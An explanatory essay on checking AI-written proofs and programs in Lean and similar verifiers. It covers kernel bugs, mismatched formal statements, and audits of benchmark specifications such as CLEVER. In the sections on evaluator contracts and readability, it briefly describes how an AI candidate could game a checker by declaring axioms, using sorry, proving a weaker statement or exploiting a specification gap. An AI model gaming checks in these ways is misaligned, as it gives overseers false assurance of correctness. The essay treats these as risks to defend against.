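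Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof passed because of a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. It also passed an outdated version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

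Mathematicians soon used con-leche on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reported in November, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof was 17.4 million lines long. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

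An evaluator that uses Lean also needs an output contract. A file can use `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and which could include the desired theorem itself. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore lists using only standard axioms as one condition for a verified proof. The evaluator should also keep its own copy of the theorem's statement, so that a candidate can't pass by proving an easier one.

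### Does the statement say what people meant?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In Lean, however, `ℕ` includes zero. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it.

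A failed proof reveals this kind of mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. For example, any theorem about all whole numbers greater than 3 and less than 4 is true, because there are no such numbers.

A Lean expert can usually check a short statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom's classification theorem relies on about 5,600 such lines, including definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a mistake that only added a spurious entry could go undetected, because every finite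 simple group would still be on the list.

Checking also lagged behind OpenAI's release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems and found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. These proofs are valid, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think Lean had checked more than it had.

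Google DeepMind similarly notes in *Formal Papers*, its AI-written collection, that Lean has checked the proofs but people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful to the original papers.

### Programs with proofs

Software developers face the same problem more often, because few programs come with a statement as precise as a mathematical conjecture. Many benchmarks avoid it by supplying the specification. In DafnyBench, for example, a model receives a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and must add the hints the verifier needs to complete a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one.

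The later study, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), also set 4,006 programming tasks in Lean, and GPT-5 solved 38% of them. Success depended heavily on the language. In another part of the study, it solved 76% of tasks in Dafny but only 31% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. None of these figures measures whether a model can work out what a program should do.

*CLEVER* (2025) also tests that, using 161 of the HumanEval exercises adapted to Lean. The model writes a formal specification from a description in ordinary English and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. Many of the references state a property of the answer, such as "at least as large as every number in the list", instead of a procedure for finding it, because a model could copy a procedure.

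In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer coding agents on the benchmark. The table shows how many of the 161 problems each one solved. The 2025 column gives the best original result on each task, when models had a ten-minute limit. The second row counts specifications that the agents judged reasonable readings of the description, even if they differed from the reference.

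| Task | Best in 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 3 | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| Specification judged reasonable | not measured | 158 | 150 | 140 |
| Program proved to meet the reference | 14 | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Equivalent specification and proved program | 1 | 55 | 56 | 35 |

Models seem much worse at writing specifications than at writing programs with proofs mostly because of the benchmark, CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. The agents' judgements of their own specifications are weaker evidence, although the researchers inspected Claude's and found them reliable.

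The faulty references also make some proofs misleading. Of the 104 programs that Claude proved correct, 34 met a reference that the audit judged faulty. Lean had checked these proofs properly, but they didn't show that the programs matched their descriptions. Such proofs were more common where the fault had weakened the specification.

Fifteen of the faulty references used "and" where they needed "if". In the largest-number example, the mistake would look like this:

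- The list is not empty, *and* the result is its largest number.
- *If* the list is not empty, the result is its largest number.

The first version is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it for all lists. The second allows any result for an empty list, which is probably what the writer meant.

A specification that no program can meet also defeats CLEVER's test of equivalence. The test counts two specifications *P* and *Q* as equivalent if, for every program *f*,

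(*f* meets *P* on every input) ↔ (*f* meets *Q* on every input)

If the first version above said "smallest" instead of "largest", the test would treat the two words as equivalent. No program can meet either specification on an empty list, so both sides of the formula would be false for every program. Claude proved two empty equivalences of this kind on the real benchmark. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input, or requiring an actual program with a proof that it meets each one.

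A strict comparison can also reject a good specification. On 13 problems, the reference was sound, but the description allowed other reasonable readings, and no agent's specification matched the reference. The agents' specifications most often differed from the references on inputs at the edge of what the description covered, much like the empty list.

*VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 Lean tasks, is more lenient. It checks whether a specification allows wrong answers or excludes right ones. According to Sosso and colleagues, an automatic prover rarely settles this, so the benchmark mostly relies on tests. The proof then covers every input, but the evidence that the specification is correct comes from a limited number of examples.

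Language models can help find faulty specifications. Claude's runs supplied most of the evidence for the audit, which found 81 problems with a faulty reference or supporting definition. At least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, working separately, flagged the reference as faulty on 77 of these, and on only eight of the other 80. A developer could run several models before a search starts, then read the specifications that any of them flagged. The models can still make the same mistake, and the person who wants the program has to decide what an ambiguous description means.

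### Goals that resist a formal statement

Some goals are hard to write as a specification. A proof can show that a bin-packing rule never overfills a bin. To prove that the rule will waste little space on next year's deliveries, the developer has to assume something about what those deliveries will contain, and only experience can test that assumption.

Readability is even harder to define. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, described the paper as "impossible to read" without help from an AI, in messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse* the day after OpenAI's release. The paper relied on a strange new construction, cited irrelevant work and scattered related claims across its pages. These problems don't affect the proof's correctness, but they make it harder to learn from. An evaluator could reward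 shorter proofs, but shorter proofs aren't always clearer, so the search would have a new specification gap to exploit.

A correct formal proof may also be of little use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe a team that was writing a formal proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. finished one with AI. The team tried to tidy up the AI-written code, decided this was more trouble than it was worth, and started again, still with a lot of help from AI. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so the code was valuable only if other mathematicians could build on it. Avigad and colleagues expect the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value for the same reason.

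Avigad and colleagues acknowledge that a formal check matters much more when a result is in doubt. OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow came with a written proof that they call mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the solution was correct.

Usefulness can depend on what people do with a result later. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines of algebraic geometry as a library for other proofs to import. Lean can check that the library's theorems follow from its definitions, but mathematicians will have to use the definitions to find out whether they are convenient.

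A construction can also be mathematically interesting without having the best score. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets. Its first construction in three dimensions used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analysing them. The researchers simplified the idea by hand, added a probabilistic argument and found a better construction, which improved on the best known result. AlphaEvolve's construction was not the best possible, and it was valuable mainly as the source of the idea.
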